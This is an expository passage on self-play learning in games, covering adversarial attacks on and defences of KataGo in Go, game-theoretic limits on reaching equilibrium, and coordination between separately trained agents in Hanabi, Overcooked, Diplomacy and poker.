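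KataGo looks much stronger against ordinary human play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), most observers had expected Shin to lose, even though he received two extra stones and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but people had already beaten it with the ring attack. Shin needed a head start to win by playing well, while a much weaker player using the ring attack could win even after giving KataGo a larger head start.

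Other agents have shown similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite parallel work in which Finbarr Timbers and others beat a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, in 90% of Go games when the replica played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on fighting-game agents trained to exploit the agents with the highest Elo ratings from several two-player training methods. Almost all of the highly rated agents were harder to exploit than one trained only in single-player mode, but human players could still beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

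Wang and colleagues regard their results as evidence against the spinning-top account, which implies that contests involving players as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Its defenders could reply that the top represents perfect play, and that KataGo, though better than any human, may still be far below it. This would reconcile the account with the results, but it wouldn't help developers much. Without knowing what perfect play looks like, they can't tell from a program's victories whether it has passed the level where cycles are common.

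Go has two players with exactly opposed interests, so some other premise of the guarantee must fail. The most obvious candidate is that learning is close to optimal. KataGo's developer explains in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on these attacks, that ring-shaped groups are too rare in self-play for the program to learn how they work, and that what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough.

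### Attempts to train the weakness away

If KataGo loses because it lacks experience with the attack, the obvious remedy is to train it on the attack. In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 it lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker for longer against the new networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different version of the same attack.

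Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and new attackers beat all three. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had at least doubled by then. The second was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer. Go programs normally use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might have had trouble recognising a large ring.

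| Program under attack | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Freshly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
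| KataGo after nine rounds | Freshly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It plays as if it could then capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture. Training the attacker took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

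The arms race is the most instructive of the three experiments because the defender did well against past attackers but not against a new one. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo typically beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers. Each new attacker generally beat the older versions of KataGo too. So there was no sign of the rock-paper-scissors pattern, in which a learner forgets how to beat old opponents. A developer who tested the defender against every past attacker would have seen it beat nearly all of them. Yet a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute and no access to the intermediate versions, beat the final defender in 81% of games at 512 visits. A good record against all past opponents is much better evidence than a win over the latest one, but it still doesn't bound exploitability.

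The defences helped somewhat. The fresh attacker won only 4% of games when the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the undefended KataGo at that level. *Beyond the Board* reports that more search also helped the December 2023 network, reducing the new ring attack's win rate from 65% at 4,096 positions per move to 27% at 65,536. Developers can make attacks harder in these ways, but the studies found no point at which attacks stopped working altogether.

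The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. At 512 visits, the transformer program lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played it and can't beat an amateur. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge. Their experiment can't separate this from a more general weakness of deep learning, since the transformer program also learned by self-play.

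Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, but those attacks are hard to find. KataGo's developer points out that ring fights vary in the size of the ring, the shape of the group inside it, the space each group has left and many other features, which combine into an enormous number of situations. Training doesn't reward an attacker for finding a second weakness once it can win with the first, so each run exposes only one or two. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them.

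## What breaks when interests are not opposed, or when there are more than two players?

In Go the players' interests are exactly opposed, and KataGo lost because its learning was imperfect. When players share some interests, learners can follow a sensible rule perfectly and still never reach an equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley published the classic example in 1964. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives it in this form, with the row player's payoff first.

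| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: B** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Row: C** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Shapley's game is rock-paper-scissors in which a tie pays nothing. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the winner gets 1 while the loser gets 0. If a tie paid each player 1/2, the game would be constant-sum and fictitious play would approach its equilibrium. Because a tie pays nothing, the players compete to win but share an interest in avoiding ties. The only equilibrium is still for both to choose each letter a third of the time, so they tie in a third of the rounds and each earns 1/3 on average.

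Suppose the row player starts with A, the column player starts with B, and a player with two equally good replies keeps its current letter. The row player wins until the column player has seen enough A's to switch to C, which beats A. The column player then wins until the row player switches to B, and play continues this way through the six cells that aren't ties.

| Row, column | Winner | Rounds in first lap | Rounds in second lap |
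|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Row | 1 | 29 |
| A, C | Column | 2 | 44 |
| B, C | Row | 4 | 66 |
| B, A | Column | 7 | 98 |
| C, A | Row | 12 | 145 |
| C, B | Column | 19 | 214 |

Eventually, each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and each lap about ten times as long as the previous lap. The runs also got longer in rock-paper-scissors, but slowly enough for the overall frequencies to even out, which never happens here. By the end of the second lap, the row player has chosen C in 61% of all rounds. The third lap takes another 6,067 rounds, and by its end the share is still 60%. Averaging the strategies doesn't help, because the averages cycle too.

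The players are better off on this cycle than at the equilibrium. They never tie, so their payoffs add up to 1 in every round, an average of 1/2 each. Each player's running average eventually swings between about 0.41 and 0.59. Missing the equilibrium can also hurt the players. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe a game in which two players earn 1 and √2 if both choose L, √2 and 1 if both choose R, and nothing if they differ. If they start with different choices, under fictitious play they always switch at the same moments, so they never match and never earn anything. Each could have averaged at least 0.59 by sticking to one action.

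A similar problem arises in Shapley's game when a program plays both sides with the same strategy. If both players start with A, they make the same switches at the same time, and every round is a tie. The frequencies of their moves do approach the equilibrium in this case, but the players earn nothing.

### Where the proof fails

In two-player zero-sum games, low regret forces the average strategies towards equilibrium. To see why this fails in Shapley's game, write u₁ and u₂ for the two players' payoffs, p̄ and q̄ for their average strategies, ū₁ and ū₂ for the payoffs they actually averaged, and e₁ and e₂ for their average regrets. By the definition of regret,

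max over p of u₁(p, q̄) = ū₁ + e₁, and max over q of u₂(p̄, q) = ū₂ + e₂.

To find out how far p̄ and q̄ are from equilibrium, we subtract what the two average strategies would earn against each other. The players' combined gain from switching away from them is then

e₁ + e₂ + [ū₁ + ū₂ − u₁(p̄, q̄) − u₂(p̄, q̄)].

In a constant-sum game the bracket is always zero, because the payoffs have the same sum whatever the players do. In other games it can be large. These figures are for Shapley's game after the two laps above, which take 641 rounds.

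| | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff actually earned | 0.401 | 0.599 |
| Payoff of the best fixed letter | 0.410 | 0.608 |
| Payoff if both play their average strategies independently | 0.347 | 0.383 |

Each player's average regret is only 0.009. But if both players drew their letters independently from their average strategies, they would tie 27% of the time, and the bracket equals this tie probability, 0.27. The row player could then gain 0.06 by switching to its best reply, and the column player could gain 0.23. Longer training reduces the average regret, since each lap adds only 3 to each player's total regret, but it doesn't reduce the bracket to zero.

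This isn't limited to fictitious play. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk study a large class of no-regret methods, including regret matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to how much the player regrets not having used it. In Shapley's game, the average strategies under any of these methods almost surely approach either the equilibrium or the same six-sided cycle.

### What no-regret self-play does reach

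In every finite game, with any number of players, low regret still guarantees that the record of joint play, meaning how often each combination of actions occurred, approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of play from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. The guarantee follows almost immediately from the definition of regret, which is the most a player could have gained by committing to one action against the whole record.

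We can picture such an equilibrium as a mediator who draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player their part. In Shapley's game, the mediator could draw each of the six winning cells with equal probability. A player who follows the instructions earns 1/2 on average, while one who ignores them and always plays A earns only 1/3. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent, so they need no mediator.

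MacQueen and Wright explain that the shared history of play can coordinate the players during training, as a mediator would. A developer who then extracts one player's average strategy loses this coordination. The table above shows this loss as a drop from 0.401 to 0.347 for the row player and from 0.599 to 0.383 for the column player, even though both still face the partner they trained with.

The set of coarse correlated equilibria is often so large that knowing play approaches it reveals little about what the players will do. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show this with a game in which two players each choose a letter, A or B, and earn 1 if they match. Each letter also has a second version that works the same way but lowers its user's payoff by ε. These penalized versions are strictly dominated, meaning that another action (here the ordinary version) earns more whatever the opponent does. Suppose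 a mediator tells both players to use penalized A together half the time and penalized B together the other half. Each earns 1 − ε, while a player who commits to ordinary A matches only half the time and earns 1/2. As long as ε is at most 1/2, neither player gains by committing to a fixed action, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium even though it consists entirely of strictly dominated actions.

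Correlated equilibrium, a stronger notion, rules this out. It lets a player hear its instruction before deciding whether to replace it, so a player told to use the lower-payoff version of A would switch to the other version. Standard algorithms also do better than the guarantee alone suggests. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that the methods they study eventually abandon strictly dominated actions. The example therefore shows the weakness of arguments that rely on low regret alone, not how a typical learner behaves.

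### Learners who don't know each other's payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no learning rule in a broad class, called uncoupled rules, reaches Nash equilibrium in every game. Under an uncoupled rule, each player can see everyone's current strategies but knows only its own payoffs. Fictitious play, gradient play and the usual no-regret methods are uncoupled. The theorem doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so it also covers uncoupled rules that nobody has thought of yet.

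One of their proofs uses three players in a circle, each with two actions and each wanting to mismatch the next player. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, restate it in convenient variables. Let sᵢ be player i's bias, which is +1 if it always plays its first action, −1 if it always plays its second, and 0 if it mixes evenly. Leaving out terms that don't affect its choices, player i's payoff is

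sᵢ(tᵢ − sᵢ₊₁),

where tᵢ is a small number that only player i knows, and player 1 follows player 3. Player i is willing to mix only if the next player's bias is exactly tᵢ. In the game's only equilibrium, each player's bias therefore equals the private number of the player before it, s₂ = t₁ for example.

When all three private numbers are zero, everyone mixes evenly in equilibrium. If only t₁ changes, player 2's equilibrium bias moves to the new t₁ and the other two stay at zero. If the rule works, player 2 must stand still at this new position. But player 2's own payoffs haven't changed, so it can't tell the new game from the original and must stand still at the same position there too. This holds for every small t₁, so in the original game player 2 never corrects a small error in its own strategy while the others are at zero. By symmetry, neither do players 1 and 3. The matrix that describes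 how small errors evolve therefore has only zeros on its diagonal. The real parts of its eigenvalues add up to zero, so they can't all be negative, which is required for errors in every direction to decay exponentially.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that respond only to the current strategies, and it requires stability in the strong sense just described. It shows only that no such rule works in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell list families of games in which uncoupled rules succeed, including two-player zero-sum games. They point out that knowing a game belongs to such a family can itself be information about the other players. For example, a player in a two-player zero-sum game who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's.

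But Hart and Mas-Colell's later article, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach a pure equilibrium (one without randomising) if the game has one. Other procedures with finite memory can bring play close to an equilibrium in every finite game. These methods essentially search until something works, which can take a very long time. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, in games with n players and two actions each, any uncoupled method needs a number of rounds exponential in n in the worst case, even to get within some fixed distance of equilibrium.

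The worst case may be rare. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when games have many players relative to the number of actions per player, a simple adaptive rule almost surely reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. This is encouraging for games drawn at random, but training games aren't chosen that way, so the result may not apply to them.

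### Finding an equilibrium is hard even with full information

A developer who runs self-play writes every player's reward function, so the information barrier doesn't have to apply. The developer could in principle feed all the payoffs into one central calculation, but the amount of computation would still be an obstacle.

In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class PPAD. Every search problem in this class has a solution, because a path that starts at a known point must end somewhere, but the path may be exponentially long. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. For two-player zero-sum games, however, linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently.

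If a self-play method reached equilibrium in every two-player game within a reasonable number of steps that each take little computation, it would be an efficient algorithm for every problem in PPAD. So no such method exists unless all these problems can be solved efficiently (P = PPAD). Finding an approximate equilibrium is also hard if the permitted error shrinks polynomially as the game grows. Like the theorem about uncoupled rules, this is a worst-case result, and many particular games are easy.

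Two-player zero-sum games can also be hard to solve. Daskalakis reports that when their payoffs aren't concave, as with neural networks, finding even an approximate local equilibrium is exactly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game.

### Can any rule converge in every game?

A rule that takes exponentially long might still eventually reach equilibrium. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) ask whether any rule converges to equilibrium in every game, however long it takes and even if the players know everything. They assume only that the rule is deterministic, continuous and memoryless. They find that no such rule exists, though in a rather special sense.

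Their counterexample is a two-player game in which each player has three actions and the equilibria form a closed loop. The loop has a hole, unlike the space of all strategies. If play from every starting point flowed steadily into the loop, the two would need to have the same number of holes, so play from some starting points must never reach it. The same obstacle appears more simply in a flat disc, where no continuous motion can carry every point to the rim without tearing the disc.

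Loops of equilibria depend on exact payoff values, so they disappear when the payoffs change slightly, and almost all games have none. Milionis and colleagues therefore add a result for approximate equilibria, which holds for a set of games with positive measure and for errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It shows that no learning rule can meet a strict requirement in these games, namely that the places where play can linger or return are exactly the approximate equilibria. It doesn't exclude a rule that always reaches some equilibrium.

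Such rules do exist. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, two of whom also worked on the original theorem, point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) that the players could pick one equilibrium and move towards it in a straight line. This rule converges from every starting point. The impossibility theorem applies only under a stricter definition, which treats all the equilibria in a connected set alike and requires uniform convergence to the whole set.

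The straight-line rule is useless in practice because it requires finding the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues prove that its steps cannot be computed efficiently unless P equals PPAD. A single step reveals a line that passes through an equilibrium, and they give an efficient method for finding an equilibrium on a given line, so computing steps efficiently would make it possible to find equilibria efficiently. They describe a second, more complicated family of convergent rules and show that it is also intractable.

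They conjecture that the same holds for every convergent rule whose individual steps can be computed efficiently, even if it takes exponentially many of them. So far they have proved a weaker version. If such a rule came with an efficiently computable measure of progress that improved at every step, the complexity class PPAD would equal its subclass CLS, which most researchers consider unlikely. They also show that the usual style of proof can't settle the full conjecture. This 2026 work therefore shows that the impossibility theorem is narrower than its headline suggests, and replaces part of it with a conjecture about computation.

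Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong extend the classical theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell to players whose strategies are quantum states. They also present games in which the best reply is obvious but no physical device without memory can carry it out.

### Equilibria that require randomising

Even if play starts close to an equilibrium, standard methods may not stay there. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, study the family of no-regret methods that cycle in zero-sum games, again in continuous time. An equilibrium is stable and attracting if play that starts nearby stays nearby and eventually converges to it. In almost all games, the equilibria with this property are exactly the strict ones, in which every player has only one best reply. A player who randomises must have at least two equally good replies, so no equilibrium that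 involves randomising is strict.

Flokas and colleagues extend the volume argument that explains cycling in zero-sum games to every finite game. The argument rules out convergence to any equilibrium in which all actions have positive probability. Equilibria that use only some of the actions need a more delicate argument. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for players who have only partial information about their payoffs.

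Shapley's game has no strict equilibrium, so the current strategies have no stable resting point under any of these methods. The final strategy from training is therefore unreliable in games where good play requires unpredictability, whether or not the players' interests are opposed. Averaging strategies over training fixes this problem in two-player zero-sum games but may not in other games. Methods outside this family, such as those with optimistic updates, can behave differently.

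### Any two-player game can be made zero-sum

The guarantee for self-play depends on having two players as much as on the game being zero-sum, though people often call it the guarantee for zero-sum games. Any two-player game with payoffs u₁ and u₂ becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has only one action and receives −(u₁ + u₂). The third player has no decision to make, so the original two face the same choices as before. Here is Shapley's game with such a player added, whose payoff is listed last.

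| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, −1 |
| **B** | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
| **C** | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The third player loses whatever the winner gains, so it does best when there is a tie, but it can't do anything to cause one. Fictitious play still cycles through the same six cells with the same run lengths, even though the game is zero-sum. The same construction works for any two-player general-sum game, so finding an equilibrium is at least as hard in three-player zero-sum games as in two-player general-sum games. A developer therefore cannot tell whether self-play will converge by checking only that all the rewards add up to a constant.

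Some games with more than two players have more structure, such as two teams with exactly opposed interests. If each team could coordinate its members completely, it would act as a single player and the two-player theory would apply. But Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2025 that when teammates choose independently, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete for a team of two facing a single adversary. This problem therefore probably has no efficient algorithm.

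In a symmetric equilibrium, corresponding players on the two sides use the same strategy. Finding an approximate one is PPAD-complete in symmetric games between two teams of three. This matters for self-play because developers often use a single network for both sides. If the two sides start out identical and the update rule treats them identically, they stay identical, so training can converge only to a symmetric outcome. Therefore, no efficient rule of this kind finds an equilibrium in all such games unless P = PPAD.

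### What constant regret adds

Since self-play isn't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in general, much recent work has tried to make it reach coarse correlated equilibria faster. Against arbitrary opponents, a learner's total regret over T rounds has to grow roughly as √T. But in self-play, each player's payoffs change only because the other players are learning. If everyone changes strategy gradually, the last round predicts the next one well, and a learner can use that prediction to keep its regret lower.

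Successive papers reduced the growth of total regret in general games from √T to T^(1/4) in 2015, and then to a power of log T in 2021. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, give a simple method under which it stops growing altogether. With n players, at most d actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, every player's total regret is at most

96√n (2 + ln d),

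however long play continues. Two other groups had independently obtained constant bounds in 2026, but theirs grow as n³ and n²¹ and need more elaborate predictions.

With constant total regret, the distance to a coarse correlated equilibrium falls as 1/T instead of 1/√T, so halving the error takes twice as many rounds instead of four times as many. But the constant is large. For two players with three actions, total regret could be as high as 421. Freund and Schapire's older algorithm has the better guarantee for about the first 80,000 rounds. After ten million, the new bound on average regret is roughly a tenth of the old one.

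The result assumes that every player uses the same method, although a safeguarded version keeps regret on the order of √T against opponents that don't. It also assumes that after each round, each player learns exactly what each of its actions would have earned on average. The work per update grows in proportion to d. These requirements don't suit a language model, which has far too many possible replies to score them all and gets a reward only for the ones it tries.

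Better feedback and more computing power would remove these practical limits, but the result still wouldn't guarantee Nash equilibrium. Constant regret brings the average strategies to equilibrium at the faster rate in a two-player zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game it shrinks only e₁ + e₂ and doesn't affect the bracket. In Shapley's game, each player's total regret was only 6 after 641 rounds of fictitious play, well below 421, but the average strategies were still far from equilibrium.

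## If there are many equilibria, which one does self-play pick, and will it work with strangers?

When a game has several equilibria, small random differences in training can decide which one self-play reaches. Suppose one network plays both sides of the two-action coordination game, in which players earn 1 each if they match, and chooses a with probability p. Against a copy of itself, the network earns p on average by choosing a and 1 − p by choosing b, so training raises p if it is above one half and lowers it if it is below. The network ends up always choosing a if p starts at 0.51, and always choosing b if p starts at 0.49. That difference in starting points may come only from the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights.

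About half of all pairs of runs would therefore learn different choices and earn nothing when paired. Larger games contain many such choices. If ten of them were independent, two runs would agree on all ten in only 1 of 1,024 pairings on average.

### The stag hunt

The two pure equilibria of the coordination game have equal payoffs, so which one self-play happens to reach matters only when strangers meet. In the stag hunt, two hunters each go after either a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Here, the equilibrium self-play reaches also affects the payoffs players get with copies of themselves.

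| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is better only if p is above 75%. Suppose again that one network plays both sides, and that each training step changes p by a tenth of the difference between the two payoffs, 0.1 × (4p − 3). Each step multiplies the distance between p and 75% by 1.4. A network that starts at 80% reaches 100% in five steps, but one that starts at 70% falls to zero in nine. A network with no initial preference starts at about 50%, so it learns to hunt hare and earns 3 when it could have earned 4.

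The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium like stag hunting payoff-dominant, because both players earn more in it, and one like hare hunting risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that earns more against a partner who flips a coin. Here hare earns 3 against such a partner and stag earns 2. Learning that starts with both actions equally likely therefore leads to hare, and would lead to stag only if catching one earned each hunter more than 6.

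This calculation assumes that each copy treats the other's strategy as fixed. A developer who controls both copies could instead train p to increase their combined payoff. Each copy's payoff is 4p² + 3(1 − p), which increases with p once p is above 37.5%, so a network that starts at 50% now learns to hunt stag. This supports DiGiovanni and Zell's argument that someone who designs every copy need not treat the copies as strangers. Training for the combined payoff does better among copies, but the stag hunter it produces earns nothing with a partner from a run that learned hare, while a hare hunter earns 3 with anyone.

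### Conventions between separate runs

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2020) studies zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents must cooperate the first time they meet. In its example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of nine levers earns 1, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. Self-play learns to pull one of the nine because the reward is higher, but separate runs settle on different ones. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is a much better choice because it is the only one that both can single out.

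Their method, other-play, trains an agent to make this choice. J(π₁, π₂) is the score when the two players use strategies π₁ and π₂. Ordinary self-play maximises this score, whereas other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers but never moves the 0.9 lever, so an agent that pulls one of the nine usually fails to match its partner even in training.

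Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players score up to 25 points by playing the cards of each colour in order, and the game ends after three mistakes. Because players can exchange only brief hints about colour or rank, agents learn to give the hints extra meanings. When two separately trained agents played together, one hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

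The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network design. Two of the methods also trained the agent to predict whether each of its own cards was playable.

| Training method | Score with a copy of itself | Score with the method's other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
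| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at self-play would have no reason to prefer any of the four. Card prediction alone helped more than other-play alone, which suggests that interchangeable colours are only one source of arbitrary conventions. For example, one other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that shuffling the colours does not discourage.

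*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) goes further and trains agents to interpret past actions as if a fixed reference player had chosen them. At the method's first level, this rules out conventions. Without them, first-level agents in three-player Hanabi scored about 3.5 points lower than other-play agents when playing with copies of themselves (20.52 versus 23.98), but about 3 points higher when playing with agents from other training runs (20.41 versus 17.36).

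### People as strangers

Even if every run of a method reaches the same equilibrium, people may be playing a different one. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play bot, losing 45% of games to three mistakes, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with a self-play bot. Yet this self-play bot had scored 20.99 with bots that differed from it only in their random seed.

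*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods by pairing them with two kinds of human-like partner. One kind learned from a large collection of human games. The other is a bot, built by Hanabi enthusiasts, that follows a published set of human conventions called H-group.

| Method | With a copy | With other runs | With bots trained on human games | With the H-group bot |
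|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| High-entropy self-play | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the H-group conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Many joint strategies can maximise the self-play score and still be incompatible with each other. The high-entropy method in *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) rewards agents for keeping their play random during training, which discourages arbitrary conventions. Agents from separate runs then cooperate almost perfectly, but when paired with the bots trained on human games, they do slightly worse than agents trained by ordinary self-play. Cross-play between runs is therefore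 useful for detecting incompatibility, but passing that test doesn't show that an agent will work with people.

### Programs written by language models

The last three rows of the table cover language models. Chirra and colleagues asked each model to write, within two hours, a program that plays the game well with programs from other, independent runs. The model could test its drafts with copies of themselves or, as Claude Fable 5.1 did, with other partners it wrote for the purpose. The researchers ran each model six times, with differently worded instructions and no access to the other runs.

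The resulting programs were far more compatible than networks trained by self-play. In one kitchen of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, networks trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 when paired with copies of themselves and −81 when paired with networks from other runs. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 174 with copies and 172 with programs from other runs. Programs by different models also worked together, and the best pairing was usually GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Earlier researchers had found that language models wrote poor programs for cooperating with strangers, but those researchers used older models and didn't let the models revise their first attempt.

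The effect of greater ability depended on what the models were asked to do. In another experiment on the cooking game, Chirra and colleagues asked the models to maximise their score with copies of themselves. More capable models scored higher with copies, but the gap between their scores with copies and with other runs was also larger. When the same models were asked to work with strangers, the more capable ones were more compatible. A stronger optimiser is better at finding specialised conventions if its objective rewards them.

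The models may agree because they learned from similar text, much as two friends who have lost each other in New York sometimes think of the same landmark. Memorised solutions don't seem to explain the result, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens, and the programs also worked well together in two new ones. The results show that language models can choose compatible strategies when asked to. But the models' weights didn't change during these experiments, so we don't know whether they would still do this after long self-play training.

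The last row of the table gives some evidence on combining the two. The researchers trained a network by self-play but also rewarded it for choosing the same moves as GPT-6 Astra's program. The network kept nearly all of self-play's strength and scored 22.0 with the H-group bot, slightly more than that bot scores with a copy of itself.

### Diplomacy

Agents that compete may also need shared conventions. In Diplomacy, seven players fight over 34 supply centres, and in the no-press version they can't talk. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack, so temporary allies have to guess the same plan. The players' scores always add up to 100%, so the game is constant-sum even though it rewards cooperation.

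In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained the program DORA by self-play, without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 78% against top human players after an adjustment for luck. For the seven-player game, where equally strong players would average 14.3%, the researchers put one copy of one program among six copies of another. The programs included SearchBot, which learned from human games, and a second DORA trained from a different random seed.

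| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

Despite its low score among SearchBots, DORA did learn to play well in a group that shares its habits. SearchBot does much worse among DORAs than DORA does among SearchBots. The last two rows show a program that used a similar training method but started from networks trained on human games and kept drawing its candidate moves from human play. It did very well among SearchBots, but among DORAs it did almost as badly as SearchBot. As in the stag hunt, the starting point seems to have determined which equilibrium training reached.

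Starting from human play is less effective if later training can move away from it. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that an unrestricted program became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. Their own program, Diplodocus, reduces each player's reward when that player departs from a model of human play. In games among a mixed group of programs, two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, compared with 15% for the unrestricted program that started from human play and 13% for DORA.

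They then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, with one program and six people in each game. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 players with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or to separate it clearly from a simpler program that averaged 23%, which was trained to do as well as possible against a fixed imitation of human players. The tournament gives much stronger evidence that using human data helps than that any one way of using it is better than the others.

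### Success in six-player poker

Self-play sometimes works well with strangers even in a multiplayer game and without human data. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus computed a basic strategy by playing against copies of itself with a regret-minimising algorithm, then searched for improvements during play. The self-play took eight days on one server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

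Pluribus played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. Facebook AI (2019) estimated that it won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands after adjusting for luck, which professionals consider a decisive margin. A big blind is the larger of two compulsory opening bets. In a second test, three professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and overall they lost 2.3 big blinds per 100 hands.

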